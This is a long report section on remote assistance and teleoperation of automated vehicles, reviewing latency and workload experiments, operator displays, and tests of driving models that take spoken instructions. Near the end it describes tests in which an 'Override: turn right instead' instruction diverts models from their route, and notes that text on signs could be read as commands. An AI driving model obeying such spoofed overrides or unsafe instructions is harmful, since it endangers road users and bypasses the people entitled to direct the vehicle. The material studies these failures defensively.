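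Restricting where vehicles may drive is cruder, but it doesn't depend on the software recognising anything. A Waymo that stays off freeways cannot enter a closed freeway lane, though the service becomes slower or smaller. People made these decisions too, in Waymo's safety committee and at the DMV, and they could do so because they saw several incidents together. An assistant who answered a question from one of the Phoenix vehicles on 19 April would have seen one odd ramp closure and probably not have known about the other four.

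Waymo's new alert for blackouts is meant to warn the staff who manage the fleet when individual requests for help increase. It should work well when many vehicles are unsure about the same thing. It would not have worked in Phoenix if, as the filing suggests, the vehicles drove past the closure signs without asking for help, because there would have been no requests to count.

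## Experiments with remote operators

Experiments let researchers repeat a scene with a shorter delay or a clearer picture. Nobody can do this with a real incident, so incident reports seldom explain why a remote operator made a mistake. In most experiments, volunteers sit in front of screens and drive or advise a simulated car while researchers change one condition at a time.

### Delay and steering

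The most commonly quoted latency limit for remote driving is 300 milliseconds. It comes from a 2019 simulator study in which Stefan Neumeier and colleagues had 28 people complete tasks such as parking, driving through a double bend and steering around pylons. According to *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026), a delay of 150 milliseconds made no significant difference in that study, while 300 milliseconds clearly made driving worse in difficult tasks such as the pylon course. In easier or slower tasks, drivers often coped with the longer delay.

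The study tested only delays of 0, 150 and 300 milliseconds, so it doesn't show exactly where harm begins. The threshold could be anywhere between 150 and 300 milliseconds, and probably differs by task. Writers have also used the 300-millisecond figure to support opposite conclusions. In his June slides, *Measuring the Feasibility of Teleoperated Driving in Mobile Networks*, Neumeier (2019) called 300 milliseconds "tolerable" based on a user study, although he set his own requirement at 250.

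Later experiments covered a wider range of conditions. *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving* (Musicant, Kuperman and Barachman, 2025) tested delays typical of current mobile networks on a simulated city route. *Operating in the Unknown* (Jernberg and Andersson, 2025) compared three simulator experiments with one in which people drove a real vehicle on a test track. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues varied delay and video quality together.

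| Experiment | Participants | Delays compared, in milliseconds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neumeier and colleagues | 28, simulator | 0, 150 and 300, added to the simulator's own | Worse driving at 300 in difficult tasks |
| Musicant and colleagues | 29, simulator | 50 and 150, added | No significant difference |
| Jernberg and Andersson | 114, simulators | 74 to 289 in total | Manageable after a little practice |
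| Jernberg and Andersson | 18, real vehicle | 155, 295 and 495 in total | Most people noticed a change at 495 |
| Trautmannsheimer and colleagues | 25, simulator | About 413, 500 and 700 in total | More steering corrections at 700 than at 500 |

Trautmannsheimer and colleagues measured the time from a movement of the steering wheel to its visible effect on the screen. Their system took 413 milliseconds before they added any delay, so the total in their "300 millisecond" condition was about 700 milliseconds. The latencies that companies gave Senator Markey cover only one-way network delay, so the delay a remote driver experiences could be much longer.

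In the same study, the estimated crash rate was 2.3 times as high with the longer added delay as with the shorter one, but the plausible range ran from 0.7 to 7.6 times. With 25 people and 0.28 crashes per drive, only about seven crashes could be expected in the reference condition, so an experiment of this size can easily miss a doubling of the crash rate.

Most drivers in Jernberg and Andersson's simulators did not notice the delay. Of those who had not been told about it, only three mentioned it, and two of those raced cars online. Others blamed stiff brakes or their own tiredness. In one experiment, 26 people who knew the exact delay drove about as well as 26 who did not. A company therefore shouldn't rely on its operators to report a bad connection. Software can measure the delay and lower the permitted speed.

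Researchers disagree about how much variable delay affects remote driving. Neumeier and colleagues found that it didn't consistently make driving worse. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) cites studies in which people coped better with a small, steady delay than with a highly variable one. Kamtam, Lu and colleagues, in *Network Latency in Teleoperation of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), consider long and variable delay almost impossible to work with. The size of the variation probably explains much of the disagreement. A delay that varies between 50 and 150 milliseconds may never become harmful, but one that occasionally jumps to a full second would.

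One remedy is a predictive display, which draws the vehicle where it should be by now instead of where the delayed image shows it. Musicant and colleagues describe an earlier simulator study by Brudnak in which a delay of 500 milliseconds cut speed by 30% and more than doubled drivers' deviation from their path. A predictive display reduced that deviation by 35%. In Musicant and colleagues' own study, the display made no difference, since a delay of 150 milliseconds had done little harm.

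Real vehicles add a mechanical delay. In *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025), Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues found in tests over a 5G network that the network and steering system together could take up to 750 milliseconds to carry out a steering command. They judged their system safe only below 20 km/h. Tesla's limit of 10 mph (16 km/h) is slightly stricter.

### Delay and answering a question

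A remote driver looks at the image, turns the wheel, sees the result and corrects it. With a long delay, each correction responds to an error that has already changed, so the driver turns too far and has to turn back. When a remote assistant helps instead, the automated driving system still steers using fresh data from its own sensors, so an extra 300 milliseconds of delay in the remote connection can't make the steering unstable.

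Delay can still make an answer out of date. Suppose that something happens at random, once every *s* seconds on average, that would change the right answer. If *T* seconds pass between the image the assistant sees and the arrival of the reply, the chance that the reply is out of date is

1 − e^(−T/s)

If *s* is 60 seconds and *T* is 5 seconds, the chance is 8.0%. Adding 300 milliseconds of delay in each direction raises it to 8.9%, while an assistant who takes 12 seconds instead of 5 raises it to 18%. A sensible time limit for remote assistance would therefore cover the whole exchange, including the assistant's thinking time, and would depend on how quickly the scene can change.

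Picture quality may matter more than network delay for some questions. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues describe an experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues in which heavy video compression significantly lengthened people's reaction times. An assistant who must see whether small red lights are flashing could fail because the image is blurred, even with very little network delay.

*Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (Hans and Walter, July 2025) compares the two kinds of help across operating conditions. The comparison is based on reasoning, with no participants or measurements. Hans and Walter considered an automated truck that drives between depots, mostly on motorways, and examined six aspects of its surroundings, from the road surface to the mobile network.

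They favour remote driving for roadworks and crash scenes, because a person can drive the whole altered stretch of road, and remote assistance where coverage is poor, because a stationary truck can wait for a message. In bad weather, a remote driver can make sense of snow-covered markings, while an assistant is better placed to choose another route. They expect neither to help much when another road user does something sudden, because there is no time to hand over.

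Much of the advantage claimed for remote driving depends on the assumption that a vehicle must stop before an assistant can help. Waymo's vehicles can request help while moving, which weakens the argument. Hans also works for Vay, a company that sells remote driving, and the comparison leaves out the mistakes that remote drivers and assistants make.

### Joining a scene cold

Situation awareness means knowing what is around a vehicle, what it means and what will happen next. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) adopts the psychologist Mica Endsley's view of these as three levels, each depending on the one before. A remote assistant has reached none of these levels when a request first arrives.

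In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, researchers showed 34 people animated clips, 1 to 20 seconds long, of traffic on a three-lane road. After each clip, participants placed the cars they remembered on a top-down view of the road and indicated how fast each was moving relative to their own. They made fewer errors in the number and positions of cars as the clips got longer, but this improvement levelled off after about 7 to 12 seconds. Their judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds.

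Other estimates are similar. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) cite research in which distracted drivers needed about 7 seconds. *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge*, a British review, gives a range of 3 to 20 seconds for drivers whose car asks them to take over.

These figures are for drivers. Researchers at Royal Holloway, a London university, predicted that remote operators would need longer, but this was not a measured result (Royal Holloway, 2021). Participants in the clip study were watching a monitor, however, so their task was already close to a remote assistant's. An assistant may also need less time than a driver, because answering a question about cones doesn't require knowing where every car is, and Waymo's assistants can rewind the recording.

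People take in some features of a scene later than others, which suggests that an assistant's quick answers are most likely to be wrong when they depend on those later features. After five seconds, an assistant can probably say whether cones close the left lane. It is harder to judge whether a gap in oncoming traffic is long enough, because that depends on speed. The vehicle's sensors measure speed well, so it would be better to leave such questions to the software.

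### Workload when requests pile up

The queueing models used for staffing assume that people work equally well under any load. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) tested what happens when requests arrive together. Its 23 participants helped vehicles approaching roadworks on a simulated motorway, with up to four vehicles asking at the same moment, while the researchers recorded where participants looked. The vehicles approached at about 120 km/h, and the assistant could see 200 metres ahead, which a vehicle at that speed covers in six seconds. A vehicle that waited too long caused a traffic jam in its lane. Vehicles went without attention for the longest time when four asked at once, and that time also varied most.

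Trautmannsheimer and colleagues placed events such as a rolling obstacle, a pedestrian and a construction site close together on each route. They recorded heart rate, skin conductance and eye movements, and concluded that signs of strain appeared in the heart data before driving got noticeably worse. Participants' own ratings of mental demand and effort rose significantly only between the best and worst conditions. Blinking and the length of each gaze hardly changed.

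The heart results may be unreliable. In the text, heart rate rises and the intervals between beats shorten as delay increases, but in the table of results both increase, which is contradictory. If the table's reference condition is labelled correctly, heart rate also rises by 14 beats a minute when the video gets better. These may be labelling mistakes, but the paper's main recommendation, that software should monitor operators' hearts and simplify the display when operators are under strain, depends on these measurements. The events in every drive were closely spaced, so the study can't show how people would have coped with longer breaks between them.

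### What the operator sees

Mutzenich (2022), in *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*, found that people understood driving videos less well when they saw a rear view as well as the front view. In another of her experiments, people made faster and more accurate choices when they watched 360-degree video in a headset instead of on a screen.

*Revisiting Direct Control* (Kuczma, Tadeja and Nowicki, 2026) reports an outdoor field evaluation in which eighteen people, mostly students, remotely drove a real car-sized vehicle around a 40-metre obstacle course in a car park. Each person completed the course with each of three displays. One showed only camera images. Another showed a raised view built from lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance. The third combined a front camera image with a lidar picture from directly above (a bird's-eye view).

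| Average result | Cameras | Lidar | Front camera and bird's-eye lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, in seconds | 149 | 168 | 144 |
| Collisions with obstacles | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Distance from the stop line, in centimetres | 45 | 28 | 27 |
| Usability, out of 100 | 65 | 51 | 78 |
| Workload, out of 100 | 43 | 48 | 35 |

Participants clearly preferred the combined display. Its advantages in time and workload were statistically significant only over lidar alone, and collisions did not differ significantly between any of the displays. These results do not support the abstract's claims that the combined display also saved significant time over cameras and that it "maximizes safety margins". Kuczma and colleagues also removed about 7% of the data as outliers, although the most extreme drives may be the most informative in a study of safety.

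The shorter stopping distances fit the idea that a view from above helps people judge gaps, which would be useful in a case like Tesla's scrape with a parked SUV in Dallas. But the operators sat in the same car park as the vehicle and used a direct radio link, so the experiment doesn't show how the display would work over a mobile network.

### FleetAgent

A better display helps only if the operator is looking at the right vehicle. In *FleetAgent* (June 2026), Peng, Chen and colleagues propose software that ranks vehicles by how urgently they need attention and explains each vehicle's plan to the operator.

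Each vehicle sends a message of about 40 kilobytes containing lane lines and road edges, the positions and predicted paths of nearby objects, and the vehicle's planned path. Camera images of the same scene would need about 625 times as much data. On a central server, software converts the message into lists of numbers and selects those most relevant to the planned path. A language model then describes the scene, explains and evaluates the plan, and gives an urgency score from 0 (safe and efficient) through 5 (safe but inefficient) to 10 (immediate danger).

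This could help with vehicles that drive into trouble without requesting help, because FleetAgent evaluates a plan whether or not the vehicle has sent a request. However, it receives only what the vehicle's own software has detected, so if that software misses the cones, the message will not include them. A response takes 4.4 seconds on average, and a vehicle at 65 mph travels about 130 metres in that time.

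Peng and colleagues tested FleetAgent on recordings from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. To create flawed plans, they replaced the human driver's path with a different kind of manoeuvre, such as accelerating where the driver had held a steady speed. Google's Gemini model drafted the reference descriptions and scores, and people checked them. The researchers counted a score as a failure if it was below the reference score or more than two points above it. FleetAgent failed in 12.1% of 1,982 cases, compared with 15.1% for the model it was built on and 13.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, both of which received the same information as text.

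That improvement is hard to interpret. The plan was the human driver's own in 1,693 of the cases and altered in the other 289, or 14.6% of the total. If the correct score were 0 for every human plan and higher for every altered one, a program that always answered 0 would be wrong only 14.6% of the time but would miss every dangerous plan. The paper would need to report missed dangers separately to show how useful the ranking is. No remote operators took part, so it is also unknown whether the explanations help people understand a scene faster or simply persuade them to accept the software's assessment.

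### Leading questions and time pressure

The Waymo's question about the school bus in Austin was a yes-or-no question that included a likely answer. None of these experiments compared different wordings of the same question or gave some people less time to answer than others, so they don't show whether leading questions or time pressure cause more wrong answers.

The nearest evidence comes from *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026), in which twenty-four people monitored simulated fleets of three, five, seven and nine vehicles and decided when to pass a stopped vehicle to another operator. Each vehicle displayed a short message, such as that it had stopped at traffic lights, sometimes with a request for assistance. Participants stepped in 92% of the time when there was a request, and left the vehicle alone 94% of the time when there wasn't. The paper doesn't report responses to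 incorrect messages separately, so these figures could reflect either reasonable trust or automatic agreement.

If operators tend to agree with the vehicle, the Austin assistant would probably have answered "Yes", so a leading question is a poor explanation for that mistake.

Perhaps more relevant, Bogg and Birrell also found that the longer a vehicle stood still, the more likely people were to intervene, whether or not it needed help (a correlation of 0.83). They attribute this partly to a preference for acting over waiting. A remote assistant watching a stationary car while others drive past might feel a similar pressure to get it moving, though the comparison is loose because participants in the experiment only passed the vehicle to someone else. More than half of the unnecessary interventions took place while passengers were getting in or out. Those stops were long, and participants had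 no information about the passengers' progress, so uncertainty could explain part of the effect.

A company could test the wording of questions without putting a vehicle on the road, by showing trained assistants the same recordings with different questions. One group might see the Austin question, another might have to say which of the bus's lights are on, and half of each group might see a countdown.

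### Students, simulators and control rooms

Participants in these studies were mostly young, and many were students. Musicant, Botzer and Richmond-Hacham recruited 148 students for a study of camera positions (*Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload in Simulated Teledriving of a Vehicle*, 2024). The largest of the earlier studies they list had 36 participants. Commercial assistants have more training and practice, so they may make fewer mistakes. But they also work shifts of up to 12 hours and see many routine requests, which could make them less attentive than a volunteer who stays for an hour. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

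The rate of events in the laboratory is less of a problem. About once every ten minutes, Bogg and Birrell gave each vehicle a situation that might need help. According to Musicant and colleagues, Cruise confirmed that its robotaxis needed human assistance every four to five miles, which would be every 15 to 19 minutes at an average of 16 mph.

Simulators are most useful for comparing conditions, such as two displays or two delays, because the same people experience both. They are much less useful for estimating how often control room staff give wrong answers. If volunteers answered 1,000 questions without a mistake, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. At the 40,000 answers a week assumed earlier for Waymo, that would mean up to 120 wrong ones.

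Field records can cover far more driving. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) analyses 183 occasions in Las Vegas when a safety driver in the car intervened because of the remote driver's performance. It grades the errors by severity and recommends training aimed at specific weaknesses. Recording a safety driver's interventions reveals mistakes that never become crashes. For remote assistance, a company could get similar information by having a second assistant independently answer a random sample of the same questions and investigating every disagreement.

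## Tests of driving models that take verbal instructions

An ordinary sentence could give a vehicle information that the preset answers of remote assistance don't cover, such as that a police officer wants the car to reverse out of a street. Researchers have built language-conditioned driving models, whose actions depend on instructions in ordinary language and which can accept new instructions while driving. In the strongest test of 2026, one of these models carried out about five in six simple instructions in a simulator with no other traffic. People in Waymo and Tesla cars can do much less with words. They can set a destination in a Tesla or request a stop in a Waymo, and separate software works out how to drive.

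### From a sentence to a path

In *SimLingo*, Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe each step from a verbal instruction to the car's movement. They built the SimLingo model at Wayve, a British developer of driving software, and the University of Tübingen. It drives in CARLA, a widely used research simulator.

SimLingo represents each token in the instruction (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers. It cuts the camera image into two square tiles, and a vision network summarises each tile as 256 lists of the same length. The image tokens, the instruction, the car's speed and the next part of the route form a single sequence, which goes into a small language model. Extra slots at the end of the sequence are reserved for the answer. The model uses both the image and the words to fill these slots, so it can produce a different path for the same street when the instruction changes.

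The slots become two sets of points. One has a point for every metre and shows where the car should go. The other has a point for every quarter of a second and shows how fast it should travel. Two conventional controllers turn these points into steering and acceleration. The car moves, the camera takes a new image, and the process repeats with the same instruction or a new one.

Nvidia's Alpamayo model has similar inputs and outputs. According to *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026), it receives camera images, a text prompt and the car's recent path, and produces 64 positions and headings for the next 6.4 seconds.

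Older designs give language less direct control over the car. A language model might pick a destination or a preferred speed, and a conventional planner would then decide how to drive. The planner has written rules and checks each route instruction against traffic lights and pedestrians before the car acts on it, as Xie, Zhang and colleagues explain in *SafeDriveVLA* (2026). If a passenger says "turn left here" while someone is crossing the side street, the planner waits. A misheard destination would take the passenger to the wrong place, but the car would still give way to pedestrians.

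A model like SimLingo has no such planner, so it has to learn from examples that "turn left" sometimes means "wait, then turn left". *Vision and Language* (2026) points out that when words influence the path directly, misreading an instruction can change the car's behaviour at once. The advantage is that the network can in principle act on requests that nobody wrote a rule for.

### Whether the words matter

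A driving model can appear to follow instructions, and score well, without using them if every recording in the test has one instruction and one matching action. For example, if a human driver slowed down for a red light and researchers later labelled the recording "slow down", a model that detects the red light will predict the same braking with or without the label.

This weakness affects much of the early work. *LMDrive* (2023), one of the first models to drive a simulated car from written instructions, came with about 64,000 short clips, each pairing a route instruction with the driving that matched it. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cartender*, checked in three ways whether LMDrive and two later models depend on the words:

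- They deleted the instruction and measured how far the predicted path moved.
- They shuffled instructions between scenes and measured whether the model's error increased.
- They gave the model two different instructions for the same scene, both of them feasible, and counted a success only if it carried out both.

| Model | Shift in path when the instruction is deleted | Pairs with both instructions carried out |
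|---|---|---|
| LMDrive | 0.18 metres | 3% |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.06 metres | 21% |
| SimLingo | 2.51 metres | 50% |

The models ran on different data, so the table is not a ranking. Qwen-Drive also received its instructions through an interface that Chen and colleagues added. LMDrive's predictions were on average within about 20 centimetres of the reference path, but the model could hardly ever switch between two instructions, and shuffling barely affected it.

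The test with two instructions is the most informative of the three, because a model can't score well on it by luck. Chen and colleagues also ran a model that received no instructions. It satisfied 20% of individual requests, because the scene often suggested the requested action, but none of the pairs.

The remedy is to train a model on several different actions for the same scene. Renz and colleagues used a simulator to calculate other paths the car could have taken, including lane changes and collisions, and wrote an instruction for each. Chen and colleagues, some of whom work for the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, used real recordings. A vision-language model proposed other actions the driver might have taken, and software discarded proposals that broke limits on the car's motion. On real scenes from Waymo's public dataset, a model trained only on what drivers actually did satisfied 24% of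 pairs. Adding the alternatives raised this to 40%, and the full method reached 57%.

Finer distinctions remain difficult. When the instructions differed only in how strongly to brake or accelerate, the full method changed speed in the right direction about 65% of the time. When they differed in whether to slow down early or late, it got the order right in about a third of 32 pairs.

All of these instructions came from researchers or software. *Instructions Before Actions* (2026) uses 135 instructions from real passengers and compares the path each model predicts with and without the passenger's words at 5,012 moments. If the words help, the prediction should move closer to what the driver then did. One of the four models was not built to take instructions, so it serves as a control.

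### When the model has to drive

Chen and colleagues used open-loop tests, which compare a model's output with a recording or a set of rules but don't use that output to move the car. In a closed-loop test, the model's actions affect its next input. The difference between the two kinds of test is very large for spoken-style instructions.

Renz and colleagues used an open-loop test to measure how well SimLingo followed instructions to change speed, change lanes or drive towards objects. It succeeded 73% of the time, while a version trained only on the simulator's standard commands averaged about 25%. Developers still use this test, for example in *Unifying Language-Action Understanding and Generation for Autonomous Driving* (2026).

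Xie and colleagues then ran a closed-loop test, in which SimLingo drove CARLA routes by following written sentences. They removed all traffic and turned every light green so that there would be no good reason for the car not to follow an instruction. SimLingo completed none of the lane changes, compared with 83% in the open-loop test.

| Model | Form of instruction | Left turns | Lane changes to the left | Lane changes to the right | All manoeuvres |
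|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | Fixed command | 100% | 61% | 59% | 88% |
| SimLingo | Fixed command | 100% | 15% | 7% | 74% |
| SimLingo, set to prioritise instructions | Sentence | 89% | 0% | 0% | 56% |
| SafeDriveVLA | Sentence | 93% | 64% | 72% | 83% |

The percentages fit a total of about 62 lane changes, so differences of a few percentage points mean little, but no successes in 62 attempts would be very unlikely if the true rate were above 5%. SimLingo also did badly with a fixed lane-change command, so understanding English cannot be the whole problem. One possible explanation is that a lane change takes many predictions in a row. When the car starts to cross the line, the next image shows it out of position, and a model trained mostly on cars staying in lane may steer it back. An open-loop test would miss this because it scores only one prediction.

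Xie and colleagues built SafeDriveVLA and also designed the test. Before the model acts, a second network predicts what the scene would look like over the next two and a half seconds if the car carried out the instruction immediately. With this prediction, lane changes to the left rose from 15% to 64%. To make the prediction, the software searches the instruction for a known phrase such as "turn left" and selects one of six standard manoeuvres, so part of the improvement depends on reducing the instruction to a fixed command. A remark such as "don't turn left until the van has gone" might select the wrong manoeuvre, although the model also receives the whole sentence. The test sentences came from fixed lists of paraphrases, so they would rarely trigger this error.

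The model also became worse at following instructions about speed. Its speed was off by an average of 4.3 metres per second (almost 10 mph), compared with about 1.3 metres per second for the best version of SimLingo. None of the six standard manoeuvres includes a speed, so the prediction could not account for one.

Passengers phrase the same request in many ways. *ICR-Drive* (Hamid, Cui and Liang, 2026) replays identical CARLA routes and changes only the wording of the instructions. It tests LMDrive and a related model, BEVDriver, and scores their driving out of 100, combining the distance completed with penalties for crashes and violations.

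| Wording | LMDrive, short routes | BEVDriver, short routes | LMDrive, full routes | BEVDriver, full routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 70 | 36 | 49 |
| Paraphrased | 55 | 61 | 41 | 43 |
| Vague ("make a turn up ahead") | 55 | 60 | 29 | 31 |
| With typing errors or odd capitals | 56 | 70 | 45 | 43 |

Only vague wording lowered the score in all four columns. This is reasonable, since a person would also have to guess which turn the speaker meant, or ask. On the full routes, LMDrive scored 9 points higher with typing errors than with clean text. This probably reflects large variation between runs rather than a real benefit, so the smaller drops elsewhere may also be partly chance. Typing errors are also a poor substitute for speech recognition mistakes, which tend to be wrong words spelled correctly.

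These results help explain why a company might keep preset answers for common situations. A button marked "left lane closed" needs no interpretation. Verbal instructions are most useful in the rare situations that no button covers, which are also the least likely to appear in a test.

There is less evidence from real cars. Hamid and colleagues mention Talk2Drive, which turned spoken commands into control sequences in field experiments. The experiments measured how often the driver took over, which reflects comfort and trust as well as how well the car followed commands. IoT World Today's *Language Model Enhances Road Navigation, Provides Commentary* describes another early system, Wayve's LINGO-2, following a route, changing lanes and stopping at red lights while it produced a commentary on its driving, but treats conversation between users and the model as a future possibility. Neither account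 reports how often a car on a public road carried out people's instructions.

### Routes, manner, facts and rules

"Following instructions" covers several different tasks, and researchers have tested them very unevenly.

| What the instruction does | Example | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses a route or manoeuvre | "Turn left at the next junction" | Closed-loop tests in simulators |
| Changes the manner of driving | "Slow down gently" | Mostly open-loop tests, plus closed-loop tests of target speeds |
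| Supplies a missing fact | "The officer is waving you through" | Warnings in LMDrive's data; little on facts that permit a movement |
| Overrides a safety rule | "Keep your speed, whatever is ahead" | Closed-loop tests in simulators |

Simple route commands work best. In its ordinary simulator benchmark, SimLingo successfully completed 66% of routes with commands such as "turn right" and 67% with GPS positions.

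Missing facts matter most for remote assistance because remote assistants usually supply them. The closest equivalent in this research is LMDrive's "notice" instructions, which alert the model to something on the road ahead. But a warning makes a car more careful, so a wrong one makes it slow down unnecessarily. A remote assistant's answer often has the opposite effect and lets a cautious vehicle proceed. In Austin, for example, a remote assistant's false "No" sent a Waymo past a school bus.

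None of the 2026 simulator tests described here gives a separate result for statements of fact that would permit the car to drive on. Researchers could test this without much difficulty by placing an officer, a bus or a bag in the road, giving the model a true statement in half the runs and a false one in the other half, and comparing how often it drove on in each half. A model that drove on equally often in both would be failing to use either the statement or its camera images.

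### Unsafe instructions

Researchers have done more work on commands that a car should refuse. A model that ignores every instruction can look safe, so Xie and colleagues tested both whether a model follows safe instructions and whether it refuses unsafe ones. To test refusal, they took 150 simulated routes and gave an unsafe instruction just as something dangerous happened. For example, they told the car to stay in its lane and hold its speed with an obstacle ahead. Most of these instructions would be harmless on another street, so the model could not tell which to refuse from the wording alone.

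| Model | Routes completed successfully | Collisions | Traffic violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo, default | 37% | 66 | 60 |
| SimLingo, set to prioritise instructions | 13% | 166 | 57 |
| SimLingo, set to prioritise safety | 38% | 60 | 61 |
| SafeDriveVLA | 67% | 38 | 9 |

Renz and colleagues trained SimLingo to reject unsafe instructions when its safety setting was on, but in this test the setting prevented only six of 66 collisions. The model had more than one collision per route when set to prioritise instructions, a change that had improved its obedience by only three percentage points on empty roads.

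Before choosing a path, SafeDriveVLA explicitly selects one of three modes: carry out the instruction at once, follow it while giving way to hazards, or override it. In one run, the car had been instructed to hold 8 metres per second when it met an obstacle. It braked to 3.4 metres per second, steered around the obstacle and then sped up again.

However, the model had much of its advantage over SimLingo in collisions even without the three modes or the prediction network. That version had 46 collisions, 14 fewer than SimLingo at its safest, and the two additions removed only eight more. Their clearest benefit was in traffic violations, which fell from 47 to nine.

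SafeDriveVLA's route completion rates suggest that many of the remaining 38 collisions would have happened even without unsafe instructions. The model completed 69% of routes on the standard version of the benchmark, which has no unsafe instructions, and 67% in this test. The comparison is loose because the routes and the form of guidance differ. Any collisions that would have happened anyway reflect a weakness in ordinary driving, which better judgement about instructions would not fix.

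Models also scored worse when given dangerous instructions in two smaller tests. On 15 routes with instructions that would be dangerous anywhere, SimLingo's driving score fell from 96 to 76 and SafeDriveVLA's from 95 to 84. Xie and colleagues also took 300 scenes recorded on real roads and replaced the correct command with one to make a turn that would cause a collision or take the car off the road. Every model they tested on these scenes lost points, from about 6 to more than 17.

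Chen and colleagues tried a gradual method. Their model calculates how to form a path twice, once without the instruction (*v*₀) and once with it (*v*₁), and combines the two:

v = v₀ + g(v₁ − v₀)

The weight *g* runs from 0, where the words have no effect, to 1, where they have their full effect. The software calculates *g* by multiplying its confidence about which manoeuvre the words mean by its estimated probability that the scene supports that manoeuvre. If someone asks for a left turn where there is no side road, *g* should be close to 0, and the car should drive as if nobody had spoken.

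The weight *g* averaged 0.77 for feasible instructions and 0.31 for infeasible ones, so infeasible instructions kept almost a third of their influence on average. Even so, the weighting reduced the share of infeasible instructions the model carried out from 53% to 14%. In a separate check, it also reduced the share of feasible instructions the model carried out from 62% to 44%. Some of the infeasible examples may have been mislabelled, since reviewers confirmed only 202 of the 228 they examined.

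Another drawback for oversight is that the car never refuses out loud. Someone who asks for a turn and gets a slight drift cannot tell whether the car misheard, disagreed or is waiting for a gap. A clear refusal would let the speaker rephrase, add a reason or give up. The same score could be used to trigger refusals, but at the middle setting of 0.5 it would have missed about a quarter of the infeasible instructions, and about a quarter of the refusals would have been mistakes.

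Xie and colleagues found that more training data did not remove the conflict between obedience and safety. When they gave the plain version of their model five times as much data, its score under unsafe instructions rose from 71 to 79, but the share of safe instructions it followed fell from 65% to 55%. The extra data was expert driving, so the model probably learned more about what good drivers do than about what passengers want.

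### What people can say to cars on the road

In July 2026, Waymo introduced a version of Google's Gemini assistant for its new Ojai vehicle. Riders can change the temperature, ask about a landmark or ask by voice to pull over, but Gemini "does not otherwise control any aspect of the vehicle's movement or routing", according to Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026). It also receives no live driving data. The automated driving system decides when and where to stop, according to 钟's Chinese trade press article *Waymo网约车Ojai搭载Gemini对话助手，三屏动态协同重塑乘车体验* (2026). This is the older design, in which language produces a request and other software judges it. Waymo's published accounts of remote assistance also don't mention the driving software interpreting sentences itself.

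Tesla's cars use Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Tesla North's *Tesla’s New Grok Feature Lets You Drive by Voice* (2025) reports that drivers have been able to add, remove and reorder destinations by talking to Grok since December 2025. The car then drives there if the driver has switched on Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which a person at the wheel must watch. According to Tesla's release notes, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.2.6*, drivers could use Grok to control only navigation. An older voice system, described in Tesla's *Voice Commands*, already controlled the heating and wipers. In July 2026, Grok gained control of phone calls, music, climate and the glovebox, according to Electrek.

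Tesla plans to let drivers direct Full Self-Driving by speaking to Grok. In June, Musk told a user who wanted to say things like "turn right here" that this would be possible in "about 3 months or so". ArenaEV's *This is when Tesla's FSD gets voice controls through Grok* reported his reply with some scepticism about the date. In July, Tesla's head of AI answered a similar request with "Working on it", according to IT之家's *特斯拉正开发Grok语音控制FSD功能，未来可像与司机对话般指挥自动驾驶* (2026), which gave no launch date. Without the feature, drivers could sometimes get the car to take a different turn by using the indicator early. It is unclear whether Tesla has since released the feature.

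Other carmakers already use the kind of model that could take such instructions. Xie and colleagues report that Li Auto has installed a vision-language-action model in customers' cars and that Nvidia is bringing Alpamayo to the Mercedes-Benz CLA. They don't say whether anyone in those cars can direct the driving by voice, and using such a model doesn't mean that anyone can. Alpamayo's published code accepts text, but the text includes a fixed description of the model as a driving assistant that produces safe and accurate actions. A developer can fill the text input with a fixed message and never connect it to a microphone.

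At Waymo and in the Tesla features known to have been released, voice assistants can affect only where the car goes or whether it stops. This limits the harm a misunderstanding can do. But a passenger who sees a danger the car has missed can usefully ask only for it to stop, and the car may take some time to find a place to do so.

### Who may instruct a vehicle

Whether an instruction is safe to follow can depend on who gives it. "Go through the red light" is a bad instruction from a passenger in a hurry but a valid one from a police officer who has closed the junction. Hogan writes more generally that police sometimes need drivers to disregard posted rules. Waymo's November 2026 recall over manually directed traffic shows that recognising such directions is not enough if the car then loses sight of the officer.

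Language-conditioned models have no built-in way to tell these people apart. An instruction's tokens don't show who spoke unless the developer adds that information and trains the model to use it. A claim of authority in the instruction doesn't help, because anyone can make one. Hamid and colleagues tested this with instructions such as "Override: turn right instead" when the planned route went left. On short routes, the driving scores of both LMDrive and BEVDriver fell from about 70 to 37.

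Those scores fell mainly because the cars completed much less of the planned route, while penalties for crashes and violations changed only a little. This is consistent with the models often obeying the instructions and leaving the route fairly safely. Whether that counts as a failure depends on who is speaking. A taxi should obey a passenger who changes their mind and says "ignore the navigation and turn right", but it should ignore the same words shouted from the pavement. Hamid and colleagues' test cannot distinguish the two cases because the models received only the text of the instruction.

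A model's cameras can also pick up text in the scene, such as on a sign or poster, which the model may mistake for an instruction.

The safest arrangement at present is to identify people by the channel they use and limit what each channel can do. A rider can use the car's microphone to give a destination or ask to stop. A remote assistant logs in to a company system and can supply facts and suggest paths. The voice link that California requires for emergency officials connects them to a remote operator, who has to judge whether the speaker is a real firefighter. Having an operator judge this is slow but probably more reliable than having a driving model do it.

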